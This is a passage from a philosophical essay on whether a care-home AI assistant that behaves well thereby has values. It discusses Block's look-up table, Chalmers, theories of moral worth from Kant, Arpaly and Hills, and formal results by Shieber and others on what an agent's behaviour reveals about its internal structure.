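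Suppose a program has one memory cell for whether it is guarded or relaxed about a resident's money, and another for whether it thinks her nephew is honest. An engineer can change the cell about the nephew and leave the other alone, and the program will then behave like something that distrusts him, whether it is guarded or relaxed. In the spreadsheet machine, distrusting the nephew would be one way of grouping the sheets, and being guarded about money would be another way of grouping the *same* sheets. The machine has only one thing to change, which is the open sheet. It therefore does not implement the automaton that the program implements, although their outputs never differ. Chalmers shows that if he dropped the requirement of separate parts, the difference between the two kinds of automaton would disappear. (The miniature care home is too simple to illustrate this, because each case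 there stands alone and neither version has to remember anything.)

This also gives functionalists an answer to McDermott's step-by-step conversion of Aunt Bertha's program into a table. His steps preserve the outputs but destroy the separate parts, such as the record of her husband's name, until only the machine's place in the list varies. Because the loss is gradual, functionalists still cannot name the step at which Bertha's beliefs vanish.

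Chalmers admits that his account lets in some impostors. In one, every component stores a copy of what all the components held a moment before. With three components, each one triples in size at every step and is about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times larger after a hundred steps. This does not trouble him much, since no such system could exist. But Block's machine could not exist either, so a functionalist who wants to exclude every logically possible table cannot dismiss the impostors for their size. Chalmers suggests requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but does not work out what this would mean. Doing so may be hard, because a look-up table's mechanism is also uniform in one sense, since it always finds the match and gives the response.

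### Block's other machines

Block says that his argument gives "aid and comfort" to people who doubt functionalism, because it undermines one defence of the view. In *Troubles with Functionalism* he had imagined a robot with a crowd of little men in its head, where a card on the wall shows the current state and lights show the inputs. Each man waits for one combination of card and light, then presses a button and changes the card. Together they follow a machine table that describes you. In another version, the population of China does the work by radio for an hour. Block doubts that such systems have minds, and especially that they feel anything. Some functionalists reply that if your best friend turned out to be one, you should not think less of his mind, since inner differences that never affect behaviour are irrelevant. That reply fails if the string-searching machine is mindless, because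 inner differences can then matter even when they never affect behaviour.

Functionalists can give up that reply and keep their theory. The little men work much like a look-up table, except that they look up a state instead of a history. The card shows one letter at a time, so it has none of the separately variable parts that Chalmers requires. A functionalist who follows him can therefore agree with Block that this robot does not share your mental states. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson discuss a version that does have such parts, because each Chinese citizen does the job of one neuron. They suspect that we deny it a mind only because it is too big for us to see as a whole. Microbe-sized philosophers travelling through a human brain might likewise see only simple signals going back and forth and conclude that it had no mind.

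Even so, the Chinese system may be a problem for one part of the role, regret at a lapse. If regret has to *feel* bad, a billion people with radios might reproduce all its causes and effects without the system feeling bad.

Block's simulators are harder for functionalists to dismiss. One starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in your body and calculates how they will move, including how light from the screen will affect your typing fingers. It controls a robot that does whatever you would do. A second simulator calculates the changes in your neurons, and a third applies a psychological theory of you. Block thinks all three are arguably unintelligent, though he admits he gives only part of an argument. When you are doing philosophy, the particle machine is calculating trajectories to imitate you. To strengthen the intuition, he replaces the third computer with a tiny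 person who reads only Chinese and has a manual about your psychology. When somebody asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the tiny person works out that you would make the noise "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it, without understanding the question or the answer.

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson discuss a similar case, based on John Searle's Chinese room. A man called Tex follows a book of instructions in Dallas and thereby controls a robot in Kowloon that talks and acts like a Cantonese speaker. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson agree that Tex understands no Chinese, but they think that the robot, the book and part of Tex's brain together make up someone else, Lin, who does. Lin may believe that she is entering Kowloon, a place Tex has never heard of. Similarly, the calculations in a simulator of Aunt Bertha might give rise to something that values privacy, even if whoever performs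 them does not.

In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (written in 1993, published in 2012), Chalmers argues that a well-designed simulation of a mind would be a mind. He holds that most mental properties depend only on the pattern of causes and effects among a system's parts, apart from whatever the environment contributes, and that a simulation can reproduce this pattern. Hurricanes, flying and digestion depend on more than this pattern. A simulated hurricane is not a hurricane because it has no wind, and an aeroplane on the ground can keep all its inner workings without flying.

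Block's own test is close to this. In a footnote he says that some creatures of this kind *are* intelligent, but that the one with the manual is not, because the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among ours. So the disagreement is partly about the simulator itself. It stores a number for each of Bertha's neurons, and Block would have to deny that the numbers affect one another as the neurons do. By Chalmers's test they do, because changing the number for one neuron would change the numbers for the neurons it connects to accordingly. Block could answer that the processor causes every change and the numbers are only data it reads and writes, but he would then need to explain why it matters that the numbers affect one another through a processor.

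### How much detail to include

Functionalists accuse behaviourists of *liberalism*, or crediting minds to things that have none. They accuse people who identify pain with a brain state of *chauvinism*, or denying minds to creatures that have them. Block argues that any functionalist theory precise enough to avoid liberalism will be chauvinist.

Block's own account of computers shows how the amount of detail matters. In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, he compares two machines that multiply decimal numbers. One converts them to binary, multiplies and converts the result back, while the other works in decimal throughout. They always give the same answers, but Block does not count them as computationally equivalent. He does count two logic gates, the smallest parts of a computer, as equivalent if they have the same inputs and outputs, even if one is electrical and the other consists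 of a cat on a leash and some hungry mice. Behaviourism, he says, is true of these smallest parts and of no other computing device. Anyone who specifies a functional role therefore has to decide at what level to stop considering how the parts work. If they stop at the whole assistant, the look-up table qualifies. If they go down to the details of human thought, they may exclude Block's Martians, who behave as we do but whose minds work differently.

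| What has to match | Does the complete table value privacy? | Can the Martians value privacy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs and outputs only | yes | yes |
| Inputs and outputs, with no exponential growth in search | no, on a strict reading | yes |
| The common-sense role, with separate parts for values and beliefs | no | yes |
| Human psychology in detail | no | no |

Pelczar accepts the consequences of looking only at inputs and outputs. He identifies thinking with the way signals leaving the brain depend on signals entering it, and he welcomes the conclusion that we are closer to building minds than most people realise. This approach seems harder to accept for values. The carer who behaves perfectly because she fears her dead mother has the same policy as a carer who loves the residents, so if only inputs and outputs matter, the two have the same values.

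Block reports that Dennett wanted to add only the condition that a system must avoid an exponential explosion of search, in which each extra step multiplies the work. Block replies that this already concedes his main point, since it is a condition on what happens inside the system. He also finds it ambiguous. If a system need only postpone the explosion, a compact version of his machine might qualify. If it must avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail, since our own minds may only postpone it. The particle simulator passes easily because it solves the same equations over and over, so anyone who wants to exclude it too will need another condition.

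Requiring a match with human psychology excludes tables, but it is chauvinistic because it also excludes minds unlike ours, perhaps including some people's if human minds differ enough. Chalmers's claim about brains avoids this problem. He argues that anything with the causal organisation of your brain, down to the level that explains your behaviour, shares your mental properties, apart from those that depend on your surroundings. He does not say that a differently organised system must lack them, so we can't use his claim to decide whether a Martian, or a care-home assistant that nobody modelled on a brain, has them.

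That leaves the common-sense role, which seems the best of these options for values. It requires the concern for privacy to be distinct from the concern for safety and from beliefs about nephews, because otherwise they could not compete or combine. How each of them works inside does not matter, so a Martian who thinks in an artificial logical language can qualify. Anyone who takes this option should expect to credit Block's neuron simulator with values. The role also has no sharp boundary. For example, an assistant might have a real, separately variable concern for residents' privacy about money, which combines with whatever it learns about their relatives, but rely on a stored list for privacy about bathrooms, letters and love affairs.

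## Doing the right thing and doing it for the right reasons

Moral philosophers argued long before computers existed that acting rightly is not enough to have good values. They gave examples of ordinary people whose behaviour was faultless.

### Shopkeepers and grammarians

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant describes a shopkeeper who never overcharges anyone, not even a child, because a reputation for honesty is good for business. The philosopher J. David Velleman contrasts him with a second shopkeeper, who would prefer to shortchange his customers and refrains only because duty forbids it. A customer could not tell the two men apart by counting her change, but according to Kant, only the second man's act has *moral worth*.

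Kant does not say that the first shopkeeper does anything wrong. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, distinguishes an action's moral desirability, which includes how right or wrong it is, from its moral worth, which is how much praise or blame the agent deserves for it. If two people give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because her accountant urged her to, their gifts are equally desirable but the second giver deserves less praise. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on happiness, can accept this distinction too. Arpaly quotes John Stuart Mill's remark that the motive has nothing to do with the morality of an action, "though much with the worth of the agent".

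Aristotle drew a similar distinction in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. A man may write a grammatical sentence by chance, or because someone told him what to write, but he is a grammarian only if he writes it from his own knowledge of grammar. To act virtuously, an agent must know what he is doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character. Crafts are less demanding, because we can tell whether a pot is good by examining it.

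The complete table resembles the man who writes what someone else tells him to. Aristotle requires a firm disposition to choose good acts for their own sake. The table is in one respect firmer than any human character, because its entries never change, but it only finds the entry that matches its record.

### Which motive earns the credit?

Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe two views of when an action has moral worth. On the first, it has moral worth if and only if the agent does it because it is right. On the second, she must do it because of the features that make it right. Suppose that a carer ought to tell a resident's daughter about two falls because a third could break the resident's hip. On the first view, telling the daughter has moral worth only if the carer does it because it is right. On the second, the carer must do it because of the danger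 to the hip. Arpaly holds the second view, as does Julia Markovits, who argues that the reasons that move the agent must coincide with the reasons that justify the act.

Arpaly argues that someone can want to do the right thing, and do it, without acting for the right reasons. She imagines an extremist called Ron, who believes that killing is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He wants to kill Tamara, but he refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. Ron does what is right because he believes it is right, but Tamara's ethnicity has nothing to do with why killing her would be wrong.

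She also argues that the desire is not necessary. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn accepts his society's view that helping Jim escape from slavery amounts to stealing. He resolves to turn Jim in, finds that he can't, and concludes that he is a bad boy. On Arpaly's reading, he can't because his time with Jim on the raft has led him to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never puts this into words. He therefore acts for the right reason without knowing that it is the right reason.

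It would be natural to give credit for both motives. Arpaly, in a later paper also called *Moral Worth*, argues that nobody can consistently do so:

1. Nobody deserves blame for acting purely from a motive that earns moral credit.
2. People who honestly but mistakenly believe they are doing right act from a desire to do right.
3. So if that desire earns credit, an honest belief that one is doing right excuses one from blame.
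4. If believing an act right removes blame, then believing an act wrong removes credit.
5. Huck believes that he is doing wrong, so he would earn no credit.

Anyone who admires Huck must therefore deny that the desire to do right earns credit. Arpaly supports the fourth step with a case of factual error. If Eve gives Sasha vitamins that she believes are poison, she deserves no esteem for helping him. A critic could reply that the cases differ because Jim's humanity moves Huck, while nothing good about the pill moves Eve.

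Arpaly also has a test for telling the two motives apart. In it, a clever teacher convinces two good people that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana, who cares about doing right as such, starts doing it, while Deirdre, who cares about things like people's wellbeing, still refuses. Their policies therefore differ, and a complete table could copy either policy. Running the test on the table would show which woman's answers it contained, but not whether it had her motive.

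### Reliability is not enough

The first shopkeeper's motive is unreliable, since he would cheat if cheating paid, but Arpaly thinks this is not why he deserves no credit. She imagines a world in which some invisible hand makes the profit motive reliably produce right actions, and she thinks his fair pricing would still be an accident in the sense that matters. She compares him to someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal, and so picks a superb novel for reasons unrelated to what makes it superb. In the later paper she says moral worth does not come from statistical reliability or from "modal robustness", which means continuing to act rightly across a range of possible circumstances.

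The complete table is as robust in this sense as anything could be, because it acts acceptably in every possible situation. If Arpaly is right, that isn't enough for it to deserve credit, because what makes the machine tell the daughter must also be connected in the right way to what makes telling her right.

The reasons for an action are connected to the machine's behaviour only through the people who wrote the table. Suppose nurses wrote "tell" beside the two falls because they were thinking of the resident's hip. The danger to her hip explains the entry, but the machine does not act because of that danger. It would have kept quiet if the nurses had written "keep private". Similarly, suppose a woman sets up a monthly donation to a famine charity out of compassion. She deserves credit for setting it up, but her bank's computer deserves none for making the payments, which it would continue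 to make even after she stopped caring about famines.

The table is closer to a version of Huck that Arpaly imagines than to the shopkeeper, who at least has a reason, though a selfish one. This Huck spares Jim because of some primitive mechanism, like the human tendency to favour animals with big eyes. She thinks he would deserve no praise, because he would not be acting for reasons at all.

The care-home engineers' rule comes closer to meeting her requirement. The likelihood and severity of the harm are part of what makes it right to tell the family, and the scores for both affect the rule's answer each time it runs. But Arpaly requires moral concern, which she takes to be a form of desire. She lists three fairly reliable signs of how deep a person's concern goes: what they feel, what they notice, and how much it takes to stop them from acting. As far as anyone knows, the rule has no feelings,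 and it relies on the nurse to notice things. It has at most something like the third sign, since the more weight it gives to safety, the stronger the claim to privacy must be to stop the assistant from telling the family.

An agent can have values even when its action has no moral worth. The shopkeeper values profit, and he may be devoted to his children. The look-up table is a more extreme case because none of its actions comes from a reason of its own.

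### The carer with the manual

People also act on answers that somebody else worked out. In *Moral Testimony*, Alison Hills (2013) adapts Kant's example of a shopkeeper. Hers gives the right change only because someone told him it was right. He may mean well, but he does not choose the act for the reasons that make it right, so Hills thinks his act is right but not morally worthy.

He lacks *moral understanding*, which Hills (2015), in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, describes as a grasp of why a moral conclusion is true. She explains this grasp as a set of six abilities. Someone who has it judges correctly that the conclusion is true and why, and can do each of the following to at least some extent.

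| Ability | In the care home |
| --- | --- |
| Follow someone else's explanation of the conclusion | She sees the point when a nurse explains why the daughter should know about the falls |
| Explain it in her own words | She can explain it to a new colleague |
| Draw the conclusion from the reason | Told that another fall could break the resident's hip, she concludes that she should tell the daughter |
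| Draw a similar conclusion from a similar reason | Told that another resident keeps leaving the gas on, she concludes that she should tell his son |
| Give the reason, given the conclusion | Told to ring the daughter, she can say why |
| Give the similar reason, given the similar conclusion | Told to ring the son, she can say why |

The abilities that involve the gas require a carer to handle a new case, and she needs the right reasons to do that. If she understands that she should report the falls because they are dangerous, she can see that the gas is dangerous too. But she cannot work out what to do about the gas if she knows only that she should report falls.

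Suppose a new carer relies on a manual by excellent nurses, which includes a rule to tell the family after two falls but doesn't explain why. She rightly trusts it and rings the daughter. Hills discusses a case in which a seriously ill friend asks you to help her kill herself, and you ask a priest whom you rightly hold in the highest regard. If you simply do what he says, you both know what is right, but only he has responded to the reasons. By the same standard, the carer knows what to do without understanding why, and if the manual doesn't cover gas, she will not know what to do about it. In *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass*, Altepeter quotes an earlier paper in which Hills contrasts someone who is "her own moral compass" with someone who merely has access to one.

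Some philosophers judge the carer less harshly. Markovits argues that when a doctor tells me to take a medicine, her advice gives me a good reason to take it, so I can act for the right reason without her expertise. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral worth and moral knowledge*, holds that a morally worthy action requires a concern for doing what is right and the knowledge that the action is right. The carer has the concern, and the manual can give her the knowledge. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that the list of abilities cannot explain why first-hand experience matters so much to moral understanding. For example, a carer who has had a bad fall herself may understand something that no explanation gave her.

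Whichever view of moral worth is right, this carer has a stronger claim to be acting for the right reasons than a table with the same entries. She follows the manual because she wants to treat the residents well and has reason to trust the people who wrote it. If somebody replaced it with a book of cruel instructions, she would probably be horrified, whereas a table with cruel entries would produce cruel behaviour.

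A person can also have either concern or skill without the other. Hills reports the philosopher Karen Jones's case of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism and racism. He can recognise gross examples but is bad at spotting subtler new ones, and Jones thinks he should take the word of the women who point them out. A con artist, by contrast, might have all six abilities and not care at all. So when an inspector tries new cases on an assistant, she learns more about its understanding than about its concern.

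The complete table would pass any test of the six abilities. It gives good explanations in whatever words the questioner prefers, and it says the right thing about the gas. It would have moral understanding if drawing a conclusion just meant producing the right sentence after hearing the reason, but Hills requires a person to judge that the conclusion is true. She says that to *exercise* understanding is to make that judgement by using these abilities, whereas the table only looks up an entry. AI researchers similarly distinguish moral performance from moral competence. New cases are a good test of people because people don't have every answer stored in advance.

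### Valuing and wanting

Arpaly treats concern as a desire, but people want plenty of things they do not value. A carer may badly want to tell everyone about the romance on the second floor, yet wish she had no taste for gossip.

Harry Frankfurt built an account of persons on this kind of conflict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). His unwilling addict has a first-order desire for a drug and a second-order desire that this craving not move him to act. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who has desires but does not care which of them he acts on. David Lewis used a similar idea in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), which proposes that to value something is to desire to desire it. The carer wants to gossip, but she wants to want to be discreet, so on Lewis's account she values discretion.

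This was part of a larger theory of what makes something *a value*. Roughly, Lewis holds that values are exactly the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. Privacy might meet this standard even if no carer or machine in the home cared about it. Smith (1989), in a companion paper with the same title, discusses theories that treat a favourable attitude to something as a kind of desire. On these theories, the belief that an act is right has a built-in connection with the desire to do it.

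Gary Watson objected to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are only more desires, so it is not clear why they should represent where the person stands. A person could be as indifferent to which second-order desire prevails as the wanton is to which ordinary craving does. Watson ties valuing to judgements about what is worth doing, which may conflict with what motivates the person. His example is a squash player who is losing humiliatingly and longs to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, but does not think doing so would be good in any way.

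On Frankfurt's or Lewis's account, a system that values something needs states about its own desires. On Watson's, it needs a way of evaluating options that can conflict with what motivates it. The engineers' rule has neither. They could add a routine that stores a set of target weights and corrects the working weights whenever they drift. This would look a little like a second-order desire, but Watson's objection applies, because the targets are only more numbers and it is unclear why they should count as the assistant's values. The table can output "I wish I didn't gossip so much", but it has no separate desire to gossip for the wish to be about.

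Huck is a problem for all three accounts if we treat them as accounts of *good* values. He wishes he had the strength of will to turn Jim in, and he judges that he ought to. So he seems to value respect for property and merely want to help Jim. Yet we admire his reluctance to betray Jim. Arpaly says that deep concern does not require reflective endorsement, since one can love someone while believing that one shouldn't. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, discusses Sandra, who craves heroin but wishes she didn't. Many people think her true self is entirely on the side of the wish. Knobe then reverses the example to argue that this is not because the wish is second-order. If Arpaly and Knobe are right, an assistant might have good values of Huck's kind without any desires about its own desires.

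### How firm is anyone's character?

Aristotle's demand for a firm character faces an objection from psychology. In *Lack of Character* (2002), the philosopher John Doris argued that circumstances with little moral importance have a surprisingly large effect on how people behave. He emphasised a 1972 experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, in which a woman dropped a folder of papers near people leaving a telephone booth. Fourteen of the 16 people who had just found a coin in the booth helped her, compared with only one of the 25 who had not. In another study, John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) sent 40 seminary students past a man slumped in a doorway. About 63% of those with time to spare offered some help, but only 10% of those in a great hurry did.

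Doris concluded that few people have traits like honesty or compassion that hold across very different situations, though most people may have narrower ones, such as being honest about money at work. If having values requires a firm character, then few people may have values, and it would be unfair to count the lack of such a character against the look-up table.

Blevins and Murphy (1974) and Weyant and Clark (1977) ran experiments similar to the coin experiment and did not find the effect. Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments have replicated better. As Hills describes them, an experimenter told participants to give a victim what they believed were electric shocks, rising in steps of 15 volts to 450, despite his screams. In the best-known versions, about two-thirds continued to the end. Jerry Burger (2009) stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons and found that 70% were ready to go on,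 compared with 82.5% at the same point in one of Milgram's versions. In Poland, Dariusz Doliński and colleagues (2017) found that 72 of 80 participants pressed every button up to 150 volts. But Gina Perry and colleagues (2020) reported from Milgram's archive that participants who were sure the shocks were real tended to obey less.

This is a problem for the objection. The coin was a trivial circumstance, but its effect is now doubtful. Milgram's effect is much better supported, but it involved an insistent scientist standing over the person, which is not trivial. These results suggest that people often act against their scruples under strong pressure, which is troubling, but they do not show that small accidents govern our conduct.

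Some defenders of virtue ethics also reply that Aristotle never expected virtue to be common, so he would have predicted that most people in an experiment would behave badly. Doris can answer that we can learn little from such a rare ideal about how ordinary people act. Rachana Kamtekar (2004) argues that the experiments test for isolated habits of behaving in one way, whereas character, for virtue ethicists, includes how a person reasons about competing considerations. The hurried seminary students, for example, believed that someone was waiting for them. Darley and Batson themselves thought that conflict, rather than callousness, might explain why some of the students did not stop.

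Arpaly's account requires less firmness than Aristotle's. She describes someone who wakes on a Sunday to a call from a charity, thinks "Oh, why not?" and donates because her credit card is near the bed. If the card had been downstairs, she would have given nothing. Arpaly sees no reason to doubt that this person acts for moral reasons, but doubts that her concern is deep. A carer who checks on a frightened resident only because she is in a good mood may likewise care about him a little. The table would check on him whatever the circumstances, as long as the entry specified it, without caring about him at all.

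## When behaviour does reveal structure: formal results

An inspector who knows only an assistant's answers can't tell a complete table from a rule with the same policy. But she usually knows something else, perhaps how much memory the assistant has or how it copes when the home expands. Mathematicians and computer scientists have shown that behaviour together with such facts can support conclusions about architecture, although most of these conclusions are modest.

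### How long a table has to be

The care-home rule takes a few lines however many cases the inspector tries, while a look-up table needs another row for every case it gets right. So if she knows the length of the assistant's program, and the assistant has passed more tests than a table of that length could hold, she can conclude that the program is not a table.

To use this argument she needs to know the length of the shortest possible table. Count as a table any program that stores some representation of each input and each output, finds the matching input and returns the output stored with it. The engineers may abbreviate the entries as much as they like, provided the program can still tell where one entry stops and the next begins. Suppose the inspector runs *n* tests and the assistant answers each in a different sentence, so that the table has 2*n* entries, all different. If the abbreviations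 have lengths *l*<sub>1</sub>, *l*<sub>2</sub> and so on, measured in binary digits (bits), then a standard result in coding theory, the Kraft–McMillan inequality, requires that

> 2<sup>−*l*<sub>1</sub></sup> + 2<sup>−*l*<sub>2</sub></sup> + … + 2<sup>−*l*<sub>2*n*</sub></sup> ≤ 1.

Under the inequality, the abbreviations share a fixed total. A one-bit abbreviation uses half of it, and a ten-bit abbreviation uses about a thousandth. When all the entries are different, the table is shortest if each abbreviation gets an equal share, 1/(2*n*), and so has a length of log<sub>2</sub>(2*n*) bits. Shortening one abbreviation by a bit would double its share, and the others would have to lengthen by more than a bit in total to make room. The whole table therefore needs at least 2*n* log<sub>2</sub>(2*n*) bits.

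A table covering 31,400 tests has 62,800 entries of about 15.94 bits each, so it takes up at least just over a million bits. A million-bit program that passes all these tests is therefore not a table. A real table would be even longer, because this bound leaves out the search routine and whatever turns the abbreviations back into sentences.

The argument assumes that the inspector knows the program's length, which is a fact about its internal structure, that the program cannot fetch answers from anywhere else, and that the entries are all different. An entry that makes up a fraction *p* of the table needs only log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, so common answers take little space. If half the answers are "tell" and half are "keep private", each answer takes two bits, and the inspector needs about 53,500 tests instead of 31,400.

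Requiring a table to store its inputs causes a worse problem when the answers are yes-or-no verdicts. With its inputs stored, the finished table for the miniature care home needs about 163,000 bits. But the engineers could leave out the inputs, list the 10,000 answers in a fixed order and look up each one by its position. That takes 10,000 bits, and most people would still call it a look-up table. To show that a million-bit program isn't such a list, the inspector would need more than a million tests, and even more if a pattern in the answers let the engineers compress them.

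Showing that the program is not a table also does not show that it follows the rule we wanted. It might follow the rule about bodily danger, which agreed with the engineers' rule on the first four cases but would have let a resident sign away her house. It might also store 20,000 rows and calculate the rest.

### Between a table and a rule

One objection is that there is no sharp line between tables and rules, because a program can calculate part of an answer and look up the rest. The care-home engineers could build at least four versions of the assistant that agree in every case.

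| What the program calculates | What it looks up | Rows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | The four scores | 10,000 |
| The privacy score and the safety score | The pair of scores | 361 |
| The safety score minus the privacy score | The difference | 37 |
| The difference, and whether it is above zero | Nothing | 0 |

A critic may say that calculating a function is just a very good way of compressing its table. Defenders of the length bound reply that in a real table each input has its own row. This remains true if the entries are abbreviated, but not if the program adds up the scores, because in the 361-row version an average of 28 cases share a row. That program ignores differences that do not affect the answer, so it has captured something about the function.

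This seems a reasonable place to draw a line, and hybrids don't undermine it, since describing them already requires us to separate the part that calculates from the part that looks things up. For values, though, the step from 10,000 rows to 361 in the table above may be the most interesting. The 361-row program has separate scores for privacy and safety, so an engineer could change one without changing the other, although the program still looks up how they compare. What a program calculates therefore matters more than whether it looks anything up, and showing that a system is not a table would not rule out a perfect actor with bad values.

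### Shieber's argument from physics

The inspector often will not know the program's length, but she does know that the program must fit inside the universe. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, the computer scientist Shieber (2007) uses this limit to defend behavioural tests. He accepts that Block's machine is logically possible. He also accepts Block's point, made in reply to worries about combinatorial explosion, that a limit on storage is a condition on what happens inside a machine. But he argues that a conversation can test whether a machine meets this condition.

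The argument begins with random sampling, as in the inspector's test on the stream of daily cases, but here the judge draws from all the conversations anyone could have. Suppose the machine can reply sensibly in no more than half of them. The chance that it replies sensibly in at least three-quarters of a random sample of *k* conversations is then less than *e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup>, which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for a thousand. A good result on a large sample is therefore strong evidence that the machine can reply sensibly in more than half of all possible conversations, including those nobody has had.

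A table that only had to pass the actual tests could be small, but one that can handle half of all *possible* conversations grows exponentially with their length. English carries about one bit of information per character, so each extra character roughly doubles the number of texts a judge might plausibly type. Shieber supposes that the universe could store one bit in every cube 10<sup>−35</sup> metres across, and rounds the total up to 10<sup>200</sup> bits. A table of that size would run out after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which takes less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could store 10<sup>1200</sup> bits, a five-minute conversation would exceed the table's capacity.

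Block wondered whether matter somewhere might be infinitely divisible, which would let the tapes fit inside a head. Shieber answers that, according to current physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely its matter divides.

The machine must also fetch its replies, and no signal travels faster than light. *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) adds this limit, which lets Shieber drop his assumption about the age of the universe. Most of a universe-sized table would be too far away to be useful. In Shieber's calculations, the longest test a memorising machine could pass falls from about 37 seconds to 27. A machine a mile in radius that stored a terabit in every cubic centimetre could only pass a test shorter than six seconds.

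The calculation is convincing for open conversation. If a care-home assistant talks sensibly for an hour about whatever the residents bring up, the inspector can conclude without opening it that it is not working from a complete table. But the argument depends on the judge being free to ask anything, so it does not apply to the miniature home, where a complete table is small. Shieber warns about the "cooked demo", in which the judge keeps to topics that the programmers have prepared and the transcript looks like a success. The inspector unknowingly ran a cooked demo when she took all her cases from the stored rows.

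A judge also cannot draw at random from all possible conversations, though one who chooses questions cleverly may do better than a random judge. Shieber claims only to have answered Block's objection to the test, and leaves open whether some other objection succeeds. His argument also does not affect Block's case against *defining* intelligence by behaviour.

### A home that keeps growing

A partial table can look good for a long time if its surroundings stay the same. Researchers in agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-seeking systems, have worked out what happens when the surroundings grow without limit.

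Suppose the care home opens a new wing every year, adding rooms, residents and tasks while keeping all the old ones. A task consists of a starting point and a goal, such as starting in the lounge and bringing a nurse to room 12. At every step, the robot's policy receives the goal and the whole history, including the starting point. Its score in a given year is its probability of success summed over every task in the home.

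1. A partial table has a finite number of rows, so its rows mention only a finite number of tasks. Call this number *C*.
2. In any other task, no row ever matches, because every history includes the starting point and arrives with the goal. The table takes its default action at every step.
3. On those other tasks, then, it scores exactly what a robot would score by always taking the default action. On the *C* tasks it scores at most *C*.
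4. However large the home becomes, the table's total is never more than *C* above the total for that default robot.

So if a policy's lead over every default robot grows without limit, the policy is not a partial table. (The researchers state their result in terms of growth rates, which ignore constant factors. That version would miss a home in which keeping quiet is right half the time, since a silent assistant's score then grows in proportion to the number of tasks, and so does a perfect assistant's. The inequality in step 4 covers this home too.)

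To conclude anything positive about the policy's structure, we need an assumption about how the robot implements it. The researchers assume that the robot uses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a description of the history and goal one character at a time, moving between states as it reads. Each state has an action attached, and the machine performs the action for the state in which it finishes.

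5. The policy must give at least two actions to infinitely many inputs each. Otherwise it would give a single action to all but finitely many inputs, and we could write it as a partial table with that action as its default.
6. Take one of these two actions. Some of the inputs that lead to it have more characters than the machine has states. While reading one of them, the machine has to enter some state twice, so its path contains a loop.
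7. The machine could go round this loop any number of times and still finish on the same action. The same is true of the other action, so there are at least two loops of this kind, one for each action.

An automaton that implements a partial look-up table loops only in its default state, which it enters once an input is too long to match any row and then never leaves. An automaton with a second loop can sort an unlimited number of inputs, most of which nobody foresaw, into at least two groups.

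That difference is real, but it amounts to very little structure. A machine that chooses between "tell" and "keep private" by looking only at the last character of its input has both loops. The loops may even be the same circuit. If a machine switches between two states with every character, and each state has its own action, the circuit counts as both loops under the theorem because the machine can stop in either state. A machine can have both loops without planning, representing the home or caring about the people in it. The premise is also hard to establish, because it concerns an endless series of larger homes and an inspector can visit only the first few.

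### What a capable agent must know about its world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy contains a model of its environment that others can extract.

Their theorem makes several assumptions. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in and has at least two actions available. Each action in each state has a fixed probability of leading to any given state, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent receives its goal as an input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

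Extracting the model is like offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose pressing the button for the care home's lift brings it within a minute with probability 0.7. We tell the robot to press the button on 100 separate occasions, and to signal at the start whether it is aiming for at most *k* prompt arrivals or for more than *k*. A capable robot will aim for more than *k* when *k* is 50 and for at most *k* when *k* is 90. Its choice switches when *k* is about 70, so we can infer the lift's reliability from the robot's choices without asking what it believes or looking inside it. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives a complete model of the environment.

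If the true probability is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

> √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with a probability of one half and an agent with δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.075 at depth 101 and within 0.024 at depth 1,001. Deeper goals therefore require more accurate knowledge. By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results can be perfect at every single-step goal, and we may still be able to infer nothing definite about these probabilities from its policy.

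They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption, but the extracted models were still accurate on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. It also requires success at fewer goals. For agents that randomise, the proof assumes δ is below one half.

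In these titles, an agent "contains" a model if its policy determines one, since the extraction uses only the agent's choices. A complete look-up table with the same policy would therefore contain the same model. Richens and colleagues regard it as a strength that their theorem holds for any architecture, and they say the theorem does not show that the agent uses the model for planning.

A related theorem shows how little architecture such a model needs. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers an agent that is perfect at a single fixed goal. If we initially know nothing about the environment, learning the agent's policy gives us exactly *n* log<sub>2</sub> *m* bits of information about it, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions. With 20 states and 5 actions, this is about 46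 bits, the same amount needed to write the policy down as a list of 20 actions. A twenty-row table would therefore carry all of this information. Harwood and colleagues say that they make no claim about the form a world model must take.

### Memory

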